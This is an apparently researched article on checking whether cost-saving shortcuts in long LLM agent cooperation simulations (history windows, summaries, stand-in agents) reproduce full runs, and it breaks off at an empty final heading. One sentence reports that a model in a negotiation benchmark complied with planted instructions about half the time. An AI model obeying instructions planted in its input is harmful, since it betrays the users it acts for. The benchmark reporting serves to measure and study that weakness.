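# Checking shortcuts in long simulations of AI agent cooperation against full runs

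## What are these shortcuts, and what is a full run?

In simulations of AI agent cooperation, several agents act repeatedly in a shared situation, and researchers record how often they choose what is good for the group. Each agent consists of a large language model, which takes in and produces text, and software that describes the situation to the model and carries out the choice in its reply. A round is one cycle in which every agent acts, and the horizon is the number of rounds a simulation lasts. A language model keeps no record between queries, so the software has to include in each new prompt any earlier rounds the agent should take into account. The prompt has to fit into the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Researchers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and commercial providers charge by the token.

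In a long simulation, having the model reread the complete record soon takes a lot of computation. Researchers therefore shorten the record or replace some of the model's decisions with a method that needs less. Either change is a shortcut, and a shortcut run is a simulation that uses one but is otherwise unchanged. It is hard to find out whether the agents would have cooperated just as much without the shortcut.

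### Two games

Most of this research uses social dilemmas, games in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical example of many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that share an online service with limited capacity. An assistant that sends more requests serves its own user better, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone.

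In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest social dilemma, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, yet two cooperators earn more than two defectors. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. But *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a rational player still defects throughout if the number of rounds is known in advance. Nothing can follow the last round, so both players defect there, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before it. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by telling its agents that another round would follow with a high probability, such as 99 percent. The usual measure in this game is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in a run that are cooperative.

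The other running example is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to study shared resources. In its fishery version, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, the software announces the catches, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills completely. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 the agents want, so they empty it. A stock below 5 tons counts as a collapse. A run lasts at most 12 months.

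### The full run and what it costs

A full run, also called the full-fidelity baseline, is a simulation in which every agent is the intended language model, and the software queries each agent at every step and shows it its complete history. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gave its models complete histories in 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma games by including all previous rounds in the prompt.

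The cost follows from the rereading. Suppose each round adds h tokens to an agent's history. The agent reads h tokens in round 1, 2h in round 2 and T·h in round T. The numbers from 1 to T add up to T(T+1)/2, so N agents together read

N · h · T(T+1)/2

input tokens over the whole run. With 5 agents and 400 tokens a round, 50 rounds cost 2.55 million tokens and 500 rounds cost 250.5 million. The horizon is ten times as long and the bill 98 times as high. The table sets these totals beside those for agents that see only the last 20 rounds.

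| Rounds | Input tokens, complete history | Input tokens, last 20 rounds only | Longest single prompt, complete history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 156,000 | 156,000 | 4,800 |
| 50 | 2.55 million | 1.62 million | 20,000 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | 3.62 million | 40,000 |
| 500 | 250.5 million | 19.6 million | 200,000 |

The formula leaves out the rules of the game, which every prompt repeats, and the text that the models write. Both grow only in proportion to the number of rounds. The formula also treats h as fixed, so it underestimates the total for games with open discussion. In those games, all the others must read what each additional agent says, so h rises with N and the total grows roughly with the square of the group's size.

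Real simulations can cost far more per round than this example. Piatti and colleagues estimated that one 12-month GovSim run used 680,000 input tokens and 124,000 output tokens. That is about 11,300 input tokens per agent per month, because the software queries each agent several times a month for its catch, its turns in the conversation and its later reflections. At April 2024 prices, one run cost between $0.30 and $30, depending on the model, and each experiment needed five runs. For *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) had about 70 hours of computing time. They simulated only the fishery, made three runs per setup when reproducing the original results, and left out the Claude models because of the price. Newer models have not removed the problem. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm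 (2026) ran an extended GovSim for at most 12 rounds and recommends a different environment for follow-up work because GovSim requires so much computing. Simple matrix games require less, but according to Liu and colleagues, most earlier studies of language models in repeated games stopped at 10 rounds or fewer.

With prompt caching, some providers charge less when a new prompt begins with text that their servers have recently processed. A history that only grows at the end fits this condition well, so caching lowers the price of a full run without changing its token count. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 500-round run would cost the same as 26 million ordinary tokens. The 20-round version's 19.6 million tokens would stay close to full price, because dropping the oldest round changes the text near the start of the prompt every time. A researcher who compares only token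 counts may therefore adopt a shortcut that saves little money. However, caching doesn't shorten the prompt, and 200,000 tokens is more than some models accept. It also doesn't reduce the number of queries, which is N·T even if each agent decides only once a round. In *APS*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that technical improvements in running models make each query cheaper, but a full simulation still needs a query for every agent in every round.

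### Three kinds of shortcut

A history window shows an agent only the most recent rounds, word for word. Once the window is full, the history in the prompt stops growing, so the total input grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the 500-round example, a 20-round window cuts the input to about a thirteenth. Liu and colleagues used windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds in games of up to 500 rounds, and found that window length can change how much agents cooperate. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tried windows of 100 and 10 rounds, among others, in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and used 10 for the rest of its experiments. A window removes text from the prompt but doesn't change the state of the game. In GovSim, overfishing still affects the lake after the record of it has left the prompt. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no shared resource like the lake, so once a betrayal has left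 the window, its only trace is in the moves that followed it.

A summary keeps some information about older rounds in fewer words. Ordinary software can write it, for example as a count of how often the other player has cooperated, or a language model can. In GovSim, after each group conversation, a prompt asks the agent to note in a full sentence anything it needs to remember, and later prompts show a list of "key memories". The design comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), whose agents store what they observe and retrieve part of it when they have to act. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) describes a recent version, in which a language model rates the importance of each memory and a weighted score selects the few that reach the prompt. A summary reduces the number of tokens read nearly as much as a window does. In the 500-round example,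 adding a 400-token summary to the 20-round window adds just under a million tokens of reading, plus any tokens used to write it. Unlike a window, which only leaves out older rounds, a summary can also misreport them. *Generative Agents* reports that its agents sometimes failed to retrieve the right memory and sometimes embellished what they knew. Such errors can last because, as *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023) explains, the agent's reflections on its memories are stored as memories too, so later reflections may build on earlier ones.

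Stand-in agents, which papers often call surrogates, reduce the number of queries rather than the amount of history. A stand-in is a cheaper model, a rule or a copied decision that replaces a language-model agent. Piatti and colleagues suggest that small, specially trained models might serve as stand-ins in larger groups. Willis and colleagues use rules. They ask a model to describe a strategy in words and then turn the description into computer code, which plays every round. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had done the same for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With groups of 256 players, 20 rounds and 200 repetitions, each mixture of strategies involves more than a million decisions but no further queries. Zheng and colleagues copy decisions. In each round, their system queries a selection of agents and assigns their answers to similar agents that it did not query. For 10 million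 agents and 8 rounds of a public-opinion scenario, this reduced the number of queries by a factor of 381, from 80 million to about 210,000. The size of this saving is not evidence of how accurate the substitutes are.

Some ways of saving computation fall outside this comparison because they change the game the agents play. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, found that conversation between agents needed too many queries for large groups, so they replaced it with a proposal and a vote, which take two queries per agent per round. A difference in cooperation between the two designs would be a finding about the effect of those rules, and could not show whether a simulation with fewer queries had reproduced one with more.

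### What the full run is a reference for

Comparing a shortcut run with a full run measures computational fidelity, which is how closely the shortcut reproduces the full run. Whether a simulation resembles people, or AI systems that companies have deployed, is a separate property called behavioural validity. Zheng and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two. Their reference simulation is a computational target for one model with one prompt, and they do not claim that it behaves like a human population.

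Researchers choose what counts as the full run, and published studies have chosen differently. The reference simulation of Zheng and colleagues queries every agent in every round but gives it very little history. Each prompt contains only the agent's profile, its last decision and a summary of what its neighbours did. GovSim as published also limits history, since its agents work from selected memories. Whether such a memory system is a shortcut depends on the research question. If the agents being studied will have the memory system in actual use, it is part of the intended agent and belongs in the full run. A researcher who added it to save tokens has taken a shortcut, and needs to compare the results with runs in which the agents see everything. The code-writing method of Willis and colleagues can also be either a full run or a shortcut. They treat the written strategy as the behaviour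 under study, assuming that users will set a policy and let the assistant carry it out. The same code is a shortcut when someone uses it to draw conclusions about models that decide afresh in each round.

A full run can also be a poor guide to anything outside the simulation. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with language models in place of the human participants. They queried every agent in every round and gave it a summary of the previous round. They tested nine models and continued with the one closest to the human average. Its agents reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the later levelling off, but they varied far less than the human participants did. On a grid of 625 players, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.069,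 against 0.170 among the people. A shortcut that matched this simulation perfectly would also show too little variation. Budget limits can make a full run less representative too. Willis and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort to save money, and the same models may choose other strategies when they reason for longer.

A change that makes a simulation less faithful to the full run can make it resemble people more closely. In a further test, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, the crudest kind of stand-in agent. On the network where some players had many more neighbours than others, the correlation between the simulated and the human course of cooperation rose from 0.62 to 0.74, even though a fifth of the decisions no longer came from the model.

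## What has to stay the same for a cooperation result to be intact?

A shortcut might give the right average cooperation rate but the wrong time of collapse, or get the rates wrong but still rank the models correctly. A researcher therefore has to decide which result the shortcut must preserve, and how closely, before comparing any runs. Social scientists faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they began to check whether separately written computer models of society gave the same results.

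### Three standards of equivalence

*Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes three standards for calling two models equivalent. Two models have numerical identity if they produce exactly the same numbers. They have distributional equivalence if statistical tests cannot distinguish the spread of their results over many runs. They have relational equivalence if their results follow the same pattern even if the numbers differ, for example if some quantity falls in both models as the population grows.

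They developed these standards while trying to make the Sugarscape model reproduce Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads among villages on a square grid. In Axelrod's model, each village has several cultural attributes, such as its style of dress. At each step, the software picks a random village and one of its neighbours and compares them on one attribute. If they match, the village copies another attribute from the neighbour, so similar neighbours become more similar. The run ends when every pair of neighbours has either everything or nothing in common, and the result is the number of distinct cultural regions that remain. Sugarscape's agents normally move around a landscape, eat sugar, trade and fight. The team stopped them from moving, put one on every site and gave them Axelrod's rule for copying culture.

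The team aimed for distributional equivalence and reached it in 11 of 12 comparisons. The models differed on a grid of 20 by 20 villages, where Axelrod's ended with 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape with 9.23. Relational equivalence still held there. Axelrod's most surprising finding was that the number of regions rises and then falls as the grid grows, and both models had fewer regions on the 20-by-20 grid than on the 10-by-10 one. The team traced the difference to a detail it had noticed at the start but judged too small to matter. In Sugarscape, every agent acted once before any acted again, while Axelrod's software picked a new random agent each time, so some villages acted several times before others had a turn. Once Sugarscape used the same method, the models agreed in all the comparisons. A shortcut can introduce the same kind of difference, for instance if the software updates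 all stand-in agents at once but lets language-model agents act one after another.

Axtell and colleagues also saw that their test counted a failure to find a difference as success, so a researcher could make success more likely by doing fewer runs. In one of their 11 matches, Axelrod's model averaged 3.2 regions and Sugarscape 5.3, but the test found no significant difference with ten runs of each. An equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still count as no meaningful change, removes the incentive to do fewer runs.

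### The standards applied to a market model

A recent replication shows how much the standards for counting a result as the same can differ. In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild a stock-market simulation that Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman published in 2016. In the simulation, simple trading programs buy and sell one asset on either one exchange or two. When there are two, ordinary traders can receive prices from the other exchange late, and in some runs a faster trader profits from the price differences. The main outcome is the traders' surplus, which is their total gain from trading.

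The team could not expect numerical identity because it did not have the starting values of the original random number generator. It could not test distributional equivalence either, because the 2016 paper gave only averages. It therefore compared the averages and checked relational equivalence separately. It first tried the comparison of averages on batches of runs from its own program, where any difference had to be due to chance. A standard t-test, set to give false alarms 5 percent of the time, gave them in 17 to 49 percent of trials, depending on the setting. The test treated the reference average as exact, although that average came from a limited number of runs. A resampling method reduced false alarms to between 5 and 8 percent.

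The 2016 paper used two sentences to describe a rule for when a trader should accept a price already on offer. The team first took the rule to mean that traders consider prices on both exchanges and pay the quoted price. In code that Wellman's research group had released, traders look only at their own exchange and name their full private valuation as their price. The table gives the ordinary traders' surplus for one set of market conditions.

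| Version | One exchange | Two exchanges, delayed news and a fast trader |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 10,383 | 5,919 |
| Rebuilt, first reading of the rule | 10,425 | 11,087 |
| Rebuilt, rule from the released code | 10,425 | 4,886 |

With one exchange, both rebuilt versions matched the original to within chance variation. A researcher who checked only that setting would have accepted the first reading, under which the second exchange, the delay and the fast trader together raise the surplus instead of nearly halving it, as in the original. The rule from the released code restored the direction of the effect and gave relational equivalence on most measures, but the averages still differed from the original in every setting with delayed news. The complete released program produced a surplus with one exchange that was 18 percent too high under these conditions, but it put the settings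 in the right order in two of the three sets of market conditions.

### What different cooperation claims require

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so even two full runs with the same settings differ, and no shortcut can reproduce their numbers exactly. Exact matches are still useful for checking the software. A 20-round history window removes nothing from a 12-round game, so if the agents have made the same decisions so far, the windowed version should send exactly the same prompts as the full version. If it doesn't, the two programs differ in something besides the shortcut.

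If the claim is that agents cooperate in 70 percent of their decisions, the cooperation rates in the shortcut and full runs must agree within a margin. The spread across runs must also match. Ten runs at 70 percent have the same average as seven runs at 100 percent and three at zero, but in the second case cooperation either takes hold or fails completely. A researcher who compares only the averages would miss a shortcut that turned one pattern into the other.

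The time until a shared resource collapses can depend on small differences in behaviour. In GovSim's fishery, raising each agent's catch from 10 to 12 tons is enough to empty the lake. A shortcut that raised every catch by 2 tons would preserve any ranking of models by catch but turn survival into collapse. Average collapse times can also match when the individual runs differ. If half the runs collapse in month 2 and the others last all 12 months, the average is 7, the same as if every run had collapsed in month 7. A run that reaches the 12-month limit also shows only that the lake lasted at least that long. Comparing the share of runs still going after each month is more informative.

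A ranking of models requires only relational equivalence, so a shortcut that changes every model's cooperation rate by the same amount leaves the ranking intact. But the ranking must also be stable across full runs. If two models cooperate at 60 and 61 percent and repeated runs vary by 5 points, their order can change from one set of full runs to the next, so a reversal in the shortcut runs is not evidence that the shortcut caused it.

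The effect of a mechanism such as punishment, which lets players pay to reduce another player's earnings, is a difference between two conditions. Checking it takes four sets of runs. Let F₀ and F₁ be the cooperation rates in full runs without and with punishment, and S₀ and S₁ the same rates in shortcut runs. The error in the effect is

(S₁ − S₀) − (F₁ − F₀).

The invented figures below, in percent, show why this needs its own check.

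| | Full run | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, no punishment | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| Model 1, punishment | 60 | 70 | 45 |
| Model 2, no punishment | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| Model 2, punishment | 80 | 90 | 65 |
| Average | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Effect of punishment | +20 | +20 | −10 |

Shortcut A raises every cooperation rate by 10 points, so it overstates how much the agents cooperate but preserves the ranking of the models and the effect of punishment. Shortcut B reproduces the overall average, each model's average and the ranking of the models, but it reverses the effect of punishment, with an error of −30 points. This could happen if punishment works only on agents who remember being punished and the shortcut removes that memory.

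Punishment raises contributions to a shared pot in experiments with people, but it did not do so among the language-model agents in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). The agents played a public goods game, a social dilemma in which four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into the pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gains from a contribution but the contributor loses. Some agents punished players who had contributed. The study compared agents with people, not shortcuts with full runs, but it shows that researchers cannot assume a mechanism will keep its effect when they change what makes the decisions.

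### Choosing the outcome in advance

When Uri Wilensky and William Rand rebuilt a cooperation model by Axelrod and Ross Hammond, they had to decide which outcomes mattered. The model's agents belong to four groups, marked by colour, and play one-move Prisoner's Dilemmas with their neighbours. In the original, ethnocentric agents, which cooperate with their own colour and defect against others, came to dominate. *Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) compares the two versions on three measures agreed with Hammond: the share of ethnocentric agents, the share of actions consistent with ethnocentrism and the share of cooperative actions. The final rebuilt version matched the original on the first two. Cooperation was 76.77 percent, against 74.15 percent in the original. The difference was statistically detectable, but Wilensky and Rand set it aside because the original paper's main claims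 concerned ethnocentrism.

They were right that the standard depends on the question, and a gap of 2.6 points does not undermine a claim about which strategy dominates. But they excused this measure only after it had failed, even though they advise researchers to set the standard in advance. In a study of how much agents cooperate, the same gap would count against the rebuilt model unless the researchers had already declared it small enough to ignore.

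A measure also has to mean the same thing in both programs. During an early comparison of the two versions, a student thought she was counting cooperative actions when she was counting agents with an altruistic strategy. Such mistakes are easy to make in shortcuts with stand-in agents, since one program may include copied decisions in the cooperation rate and another may count only the model's own answers. Researchers also have to specify which period they compare. Wilensky and Rand compared the last 100 of 2,000 steps, but note that one could also compare several intermediate points or the whole run. Two runs can end at the same cooperation rate after one has declined steadily and the other has collapsed and recovered, so the final rate alone cannot support a claim about how cooperation develops over a long horizon.

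### Groups can agree while individuals differ

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used language models to repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in which each player interacts with its neighbours in a network. As a group, the agents behaved much like the people. Cooperation followed a similar course over time, and in both populations its level was similar on the regular grid and on the network with unequal numbers of neighbours. The agents cooperated somewhat less than people did, at 29.1 percent against 36.8 percent on the grid. Part of the agreement is due to selection, because the researchers chose this model for its closeness to the human average. The other eight models, all open-weight, produced very different amounts of cooperation.

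Individual agents did not behave like individual people. They varied less and responded differently to their neighbours. The researchers measured how likely a player was to cooperate, given its own last move and the share of its neighbours who had just cooperated. For grid players who had just cooperated, the typical gap between the simulated and human probabilities was 0.40. For those who had just defected, the simulated probability moved in the opposite direction from the human one as the share of cooperating neighbours rose.

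*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar mismatch in a public goods game where groups could both punish and reward. Agents using Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while conventional language models such as Llama-3.3-70B punished at most once for every two rewards. The agents' and people's contributions would probably stop matching if the experimenter removed rewards.

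Both studies compared language models with people, so their results cannot show that a shortcut departs from a full run. But a full agent and its stand-in can follow different decision rules and still produce nearly the same group result, just as a person and a language model can. A researcher can use the same measurements to compare full and shortcut runs, checking how individual cooperation rates are spread and how agents respond to the last round.

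Whether a mismatch between individuals matters depends on the claim. Suppose one group has ten agents who each cooperate half the time, and another has five who always cooperate and five who never do. Both groups cooperate 50 percent of the time. If a new rule excludes the two least cooperative members, the first group stays at 50 percent and the second rises to 62.5 percent. Using the first group as a stand-in for the second would give the right cooperation rate for the original game but miss the effect of the rule. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues similarly consider group-level agreement informative for forecasts under conditions close to those tested, but consider individual variation and decision rules essential for studying interventions.

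Individual responses can also resemble people's when the group's behavior does not. Teo told agents the others' average contribution and asked how much they would contribute themselves. The largest model raised its contribution by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token from the others, much as people do. In the repeated game, however, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while those of the language models stayed level or rose. A study of how cooperation changes over time therefore has to check the group's behavior across rounds directly, even if single decisions agree.

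### Outcomes that random agents already reproduce

Some simulation results are the same however the agents behave. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) screens for these before testing cheap stand-in agents. It replaces the agents with a policy without the behaviour of interest, such as a coin toss. If the simulation still produces the published result, the paper rejects that result as a test of the stand-ins.

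The main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. The EconAgent paper reports that the simulation reproduces Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. When Itkin let households decide by coin toss whether to work, the correlation was −0.998. Output in EconAgent is almost a linear function of the number of people working, so output and unemployment must move in opposite directions however households decide. Matching the published correlation therefore does not show that a stand-in for the language model behaves as the model does. EconAgent also shows a Phillips curve, in which inflation is lower when unemployment is higher, and this result does depend on household behaviour. The software contains no direct link from employment to wages, and the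 pattern vanished when Itkin used households whose willingness to work did not rise with prices.

The same check works for a cooperation game. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator nothing. Their joint earnings are 6, 2 or 5 points. If both players choose their moves by coin toss, the correlation between the number of cooperative moves in a round and joint earnings is 0.94. In Teo's public goods game, the correlation is exactly 1, because each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total no matter who gives it. The payoff rules are enough to produce the finding that cooperative groups earn more, so a shortcut that reproduces this finding hasn't been shown to preserve the agents' behavior.

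Survival in the fishery can be nearly as uninformative. If each of the five agents catches a random amount between nothing and a fifth of the stock, they leave half the fish on average, the fish double, and most runs last the full 12 months. If the random catches range up to the whole stock, the lake almost always collapses in the first month. Because the result depends on the random policy, it is worth trying more than one. How far agents reduce their catches after the group has agreed on a limit would be a more demanding measure, since random agents ignore agreements.

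A useful comparison for shortcuts that cut history is a weighted coin flip that produces cooperation at the full agents' average rate. Because the flip doesn't depend on past moves, it cannot reproduce the difference between how often an agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated and how often it does so after a defection. For a coin, that difference is zero apart from chance. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used a coin weighted to the human average as a baseline for the spread of individual cooperation rates. On the network with unequal numbers of neighbours, the coin's distribution was closer to the human one (a distance of 0.074) than the language model's was (0.091). Part of this advantage came from setting the coin to the human average.

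Comparing full runs with a fixed rule can show that a game is a poor test of shortcuts. If agents in the full runs cooperate 99 percent of the time, a rule that always cooperates comes within one percentage point of their cooperation rate, and so will almost any shortcut. A useful test needs a version of the game in which agents in the full runs sometimes defect and base their choices on what has happened before.

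## How is a shortcut compared with full runs over a short horizon?

Suppose a researcher wants to study 500 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma but can run only 50 with complete histories. Before relying on a 20-round history window as a shortcut, the researcher runs the 50-round game several times with complete histories and several times with the window, then compares the results. The experiment has to be designed so that the researcher can tell whether a difference comes from the window, from something else that changed along with it, or from chance.

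### Changing only one thing

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the researcher should request a fixed version and record its exact identifier. Alternating full and shortcut runs also helps, because an unannounced update would then affect both sets. Both sets must also use the same sampling settings, especially temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most probable token.

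*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives these details for 3,950 games with five models. Each game has six players, who start with 40 units apiece, and lasts ten rounds. Every round, a player pays nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common pool. Unless the group has collected at least 120 units by the end, all players risk losing whatever they kept. Every player sees all earlier contributions, so these are full runs.

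The prompts for the shortcut and the full run should differ only in the part that the shortcut removes or replaces. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. The agents cooperated in 98.2 percent of decisions when the instructions to be strategic and maximize their long-term payoff were written in plain sentences, and in 23.0 percent when nearly the same instructions were written as a bulleted list. A researcher who both introduced a history window and reformatted the instructions could not tell which change had affected cooperation.

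The short test should also give agents the same information about when the game ends as the long simulation will. Huynh and colleagues told agents that their game would last ten rounds. Agents using Qwen3-235B almost always contributed 2 units in the first nine rounds, but 95 percent of them contributed nothing in the last. If agents know that a test will last 50 rounds, its results may include behaviour that would appear only at the end of a 500-round simulation.

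The software that reads the replies can also create a difference between full and shortcut runs. Ye and colleagues counted a reply as a defection if it still had no valid move after one retry. Under that rule, a shortcut that produced more badly formatted replies would make agents seem less cooperative. The researcher should count unreadable replies separately for each type of run.

If the game includes random events, both sets of runs can use the same draws. This removes one source of chance from the comparison, but the draws may still be unusual. Huynh and colleagues used the same ten random numbers throughout to decide whether a group that missed the target lost its money. In the main games with six copies of one model, 96 groups lost their money, when about 69 losses would be expected from the stated risks. The researchers therefore analysed expected payoffs instead of the agents' final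 money.

The test has to last longer than the window. A window that keeps the last 20 rounds removes nothing until round 22, so the researcher can reduce computation by playing the first 21 rounds once and saving the state. The researcher then continues from that state three times, twice with the complete history and once with the window. The difference between the two full-history continuations shows how much runs with the same past vary by chance. Continuations from one saved state are not independent, so the researcher needs to repeat this with many separately played openings.

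### Comparing full runs with each other

We can't expect a shortcut run to match a full run more closely than another full run does. Suppose the cooperation rates of full runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. Two full runs then differ by 9 points on average. Runs of a perfect shortcut would follow the same curve, so they would also differ from a full run by 9 points on average. A researcher who had not compared the full runs with each other might mistake this difference for an error in the shortcut.

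A smaller gap between a shortcut and a full run can mean that the shortcut is faulty. A shortcut that always produced the average cooperation rate would have lost all the variation between runs, yet it would differ from a full run by only 6.4 points on average.

To measure how much groups of full runs differ by chance, the researcher can repeatedly split the full runs at random into two equal groups, for example 20 runs into two groups of ten, and record the difference each time. If ten shortcut runs differ from ten full runs by no more than these groups usually differ from each other, the experiment has found no sign that the shortcut changes the results. Whether it could have detected a change depends on the number of runs and the equivalence margin.

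In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a baseline of this kind when they replaced the decision rules in ten classic social simulations with language models. They scored each run by its closeness to the average of ten rule-based runs, with 1 for perfect agreement. The rule-based runs scored 0.911, and the versions with language models scored between 0.885 and 0.900, which is 0.011 to 0.026 below the baseline. Language models can also score above the baseline, as two did in one simulation because their results varied less around the average than those of the rule-based runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule-based runs were nearly identical, and all three language models scored well below them.

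Huynh and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the same prompts, asking some extra questions in separate queries that had no effect on the game. They also repeated it at temperature zero instead of the usual 0.7. The table shows the average number of units that each agent contributed over a whole game, with each figure based on 20 games.

| Model | Original runs | Repeated runs | Temperature zero |
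|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 35.1 |

The averages hardly changed, but one effect shrank. In the original runs, Grok 4.20 contributed 6.2 units more when the risk of losing everything was 90 percent than when it was 10 percent. In the repeated runs, it contributed only 1.9 units more. If a shortcut had produced the 1.9-unit difference, a researcher with only the original runs for comparison might have blamed the shortcut.

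Some outcomes also vary more than others. At the ten risk levels above zero, GPT-5.6 Luna's average contribution stayed between 19.7 and 20.1 units, but the share of its groups that reached the target ranged from 50 to 90 percent. Each level had only ten games, and a group in which everyone contributes exactly 20 units fails if a single payment is missing. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain on behalf of users, shows the same contrast. In three runs with different random seeds, Qwen3.5-9B's main success rate was 30, 30 and 29 percent, while it complied with planted instructions 57, 46 and 47 percent of the time.

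### How far identical runs drift apart

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make full runs identical. Among ten games with the same settings, Huynh and colleagues found an average of 5.5 distinct records at temperature zero and 6.6 at 0.7. They counted two games as the same only if each of the six agents made the same ten moves in both. Fixing the random seed isn't enough either, because servers often process several requests together, and the grouping can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), a simulation study that fixed its seeds and used ten runs per condition, warns that exact actions still cannot be reproduced.

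Runs can also diverge when the calculations are perfectly repeatable. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) studied committees of five agents that discussed a policy choice for 20 rounds, rather than playing a cooperation game. On the researchers' own hardware, exact reruns produced identical transcripts. They then tested 20 versions of each scenario, including the original, that differed in wording or formatting but had the same meaning. Across versions, the committees' preferences moved apart as the discussions went on, and the final recommendation often changed. A history window changes the prompt far more than these rewordings did, so it would probably make individual runs diverge even if the missing rounds were irrelevant to the agents' choices.

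Shimao and colleagues also used commercial models at temperature zero, with about 20 runs per condition and the same prompt each time. In a health-policy scenario, their estimates imply that the average distance between runs grew by about 46 percent from round 3 to round 20 in committees of identical agents without assigned roles, and about fivefold in committees that mixed several models. When agents saw only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, the runs moved apart more slowly in all four scenarios. A history window might similarly make cooperation runs more alike without changing their average.

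A follow-up study, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), looked at where such differences begin. A language model scores every candidate for the next token, and at temperature zero it picks the one with the highest score. The researchers disturbed the model's internal calculations by varying amounts at selected tokens. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the two best candidates had similar scores, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the best candidate had a clear lead.

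They then let 15 of the changed discussions continue to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but preferences or decisions changed in only four, and the final decision changed in three of those. This study also concerned policy deliberation, and its disturbances were artificial, so we can't use it to estimate how often ordinary runs diverge this way. In a cooperation game, the same process could turn a cooperative move into a defection when the two moves have similar scores.

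More agents do not necessarily average out the differences. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend songs after reading their titles and lyrics, a task that involves social influence but no cooperation. For each of 13 models, they created eight parallel worlds of 720 agents. The agents acted in turn and saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. In eight more worlds, the list also put the most popular songs first. A separate group of 1,440 agents chose without seeing any recommendations.

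To measure chance variation, they split the independent agents into random halves 1,000 times and compared each song's share of the recommendations. The shares were nearly the same in both halves. They differed much more between the parallel worlds for every model, because early recommendations attracted later ones. For all 13 models, when the list put popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the independent agents' choices did. A world of 720 interacting agents therefore counts as one run. Treating its decisions as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

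Results in some cooperation games vary very little between runs. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the three larger models each played 50-round games ten times. When they answered directly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled into cooperation every time, with no variation in the final measure. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports almost no variation within models over 30 runs. In such games, statistical tests can detect even a trivial difference, so the researcher needs an equivalence margin to decide whether it matters. Evidence about variation in committees or song choices cannot replace repeated full runs of the game under study.

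### Why a shortcut should not have to copy one run

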